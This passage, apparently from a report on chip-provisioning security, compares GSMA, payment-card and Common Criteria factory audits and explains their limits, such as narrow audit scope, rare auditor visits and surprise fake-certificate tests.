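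| | GSMA accreditation | Payment-card production standards | Common Criteria site evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors assess | A site that produces SIM cards or manages eSIM data | A site that makes or personalises bank cards | A site involved in developing or making an evaluated product |
| People and premises | Staff screening and restricted areas | Staff screening, restricted areas and cameras | Measures to protect the design and the product during development and production |
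| Keys | Controlled key management, with sensitive steps that need two people | Two people for key handling, with no one person knowing a whole key | Protection of secrets to the level the evaluation requires |
| Counting | An audit trail that accounts for products made, rejected and destroyed | Card counts and investigation of discrepancies | Control of versions and deliveries, and of rejects where relevant |

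The payment-card rules are probably the best model for protecting a vendor's master secrets. The GSMA's accounting rules are closer to what a test house needs to catch false enrolments. Common Criteria can connect the site to a particular chip design, but an evaluation of the chip doesn't necessarily cover every system that issues its certificates. Google Cloud states that Titan's provisioning room meets ISO and Common Criteria standards. CHIPS Alliance's guide for Caliptra excludes the security of provisioning infrastructure, so using Caliptra doesn't show that a vendor's factory is secure.

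An audit can show that the cameras work, that an HSM requires two smartcards and that last month's certificates match last month's chips, but not that nobody has ever copied a secret, because a copy may leave no trace. A corrupt employee can also wait for the auditors to leave. If auditors spend five days at a site every two years, they are present on only 0.7% of days.

Audits also depend on their scope. CrossCert narrowed its audit to save money, and years of audits in Estonia missed the machines that were making keys outside the cards. A vendor could supplement ordinary audits with surprise tests, in which an auditor secretly requests a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. If the factory's systems issue it and nobody complains, the vendor has found a flaw that a review of written procedures would probably have missed. But a site acting on a government's orders could catch the auditor's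 false request and still approve the government's false requests.
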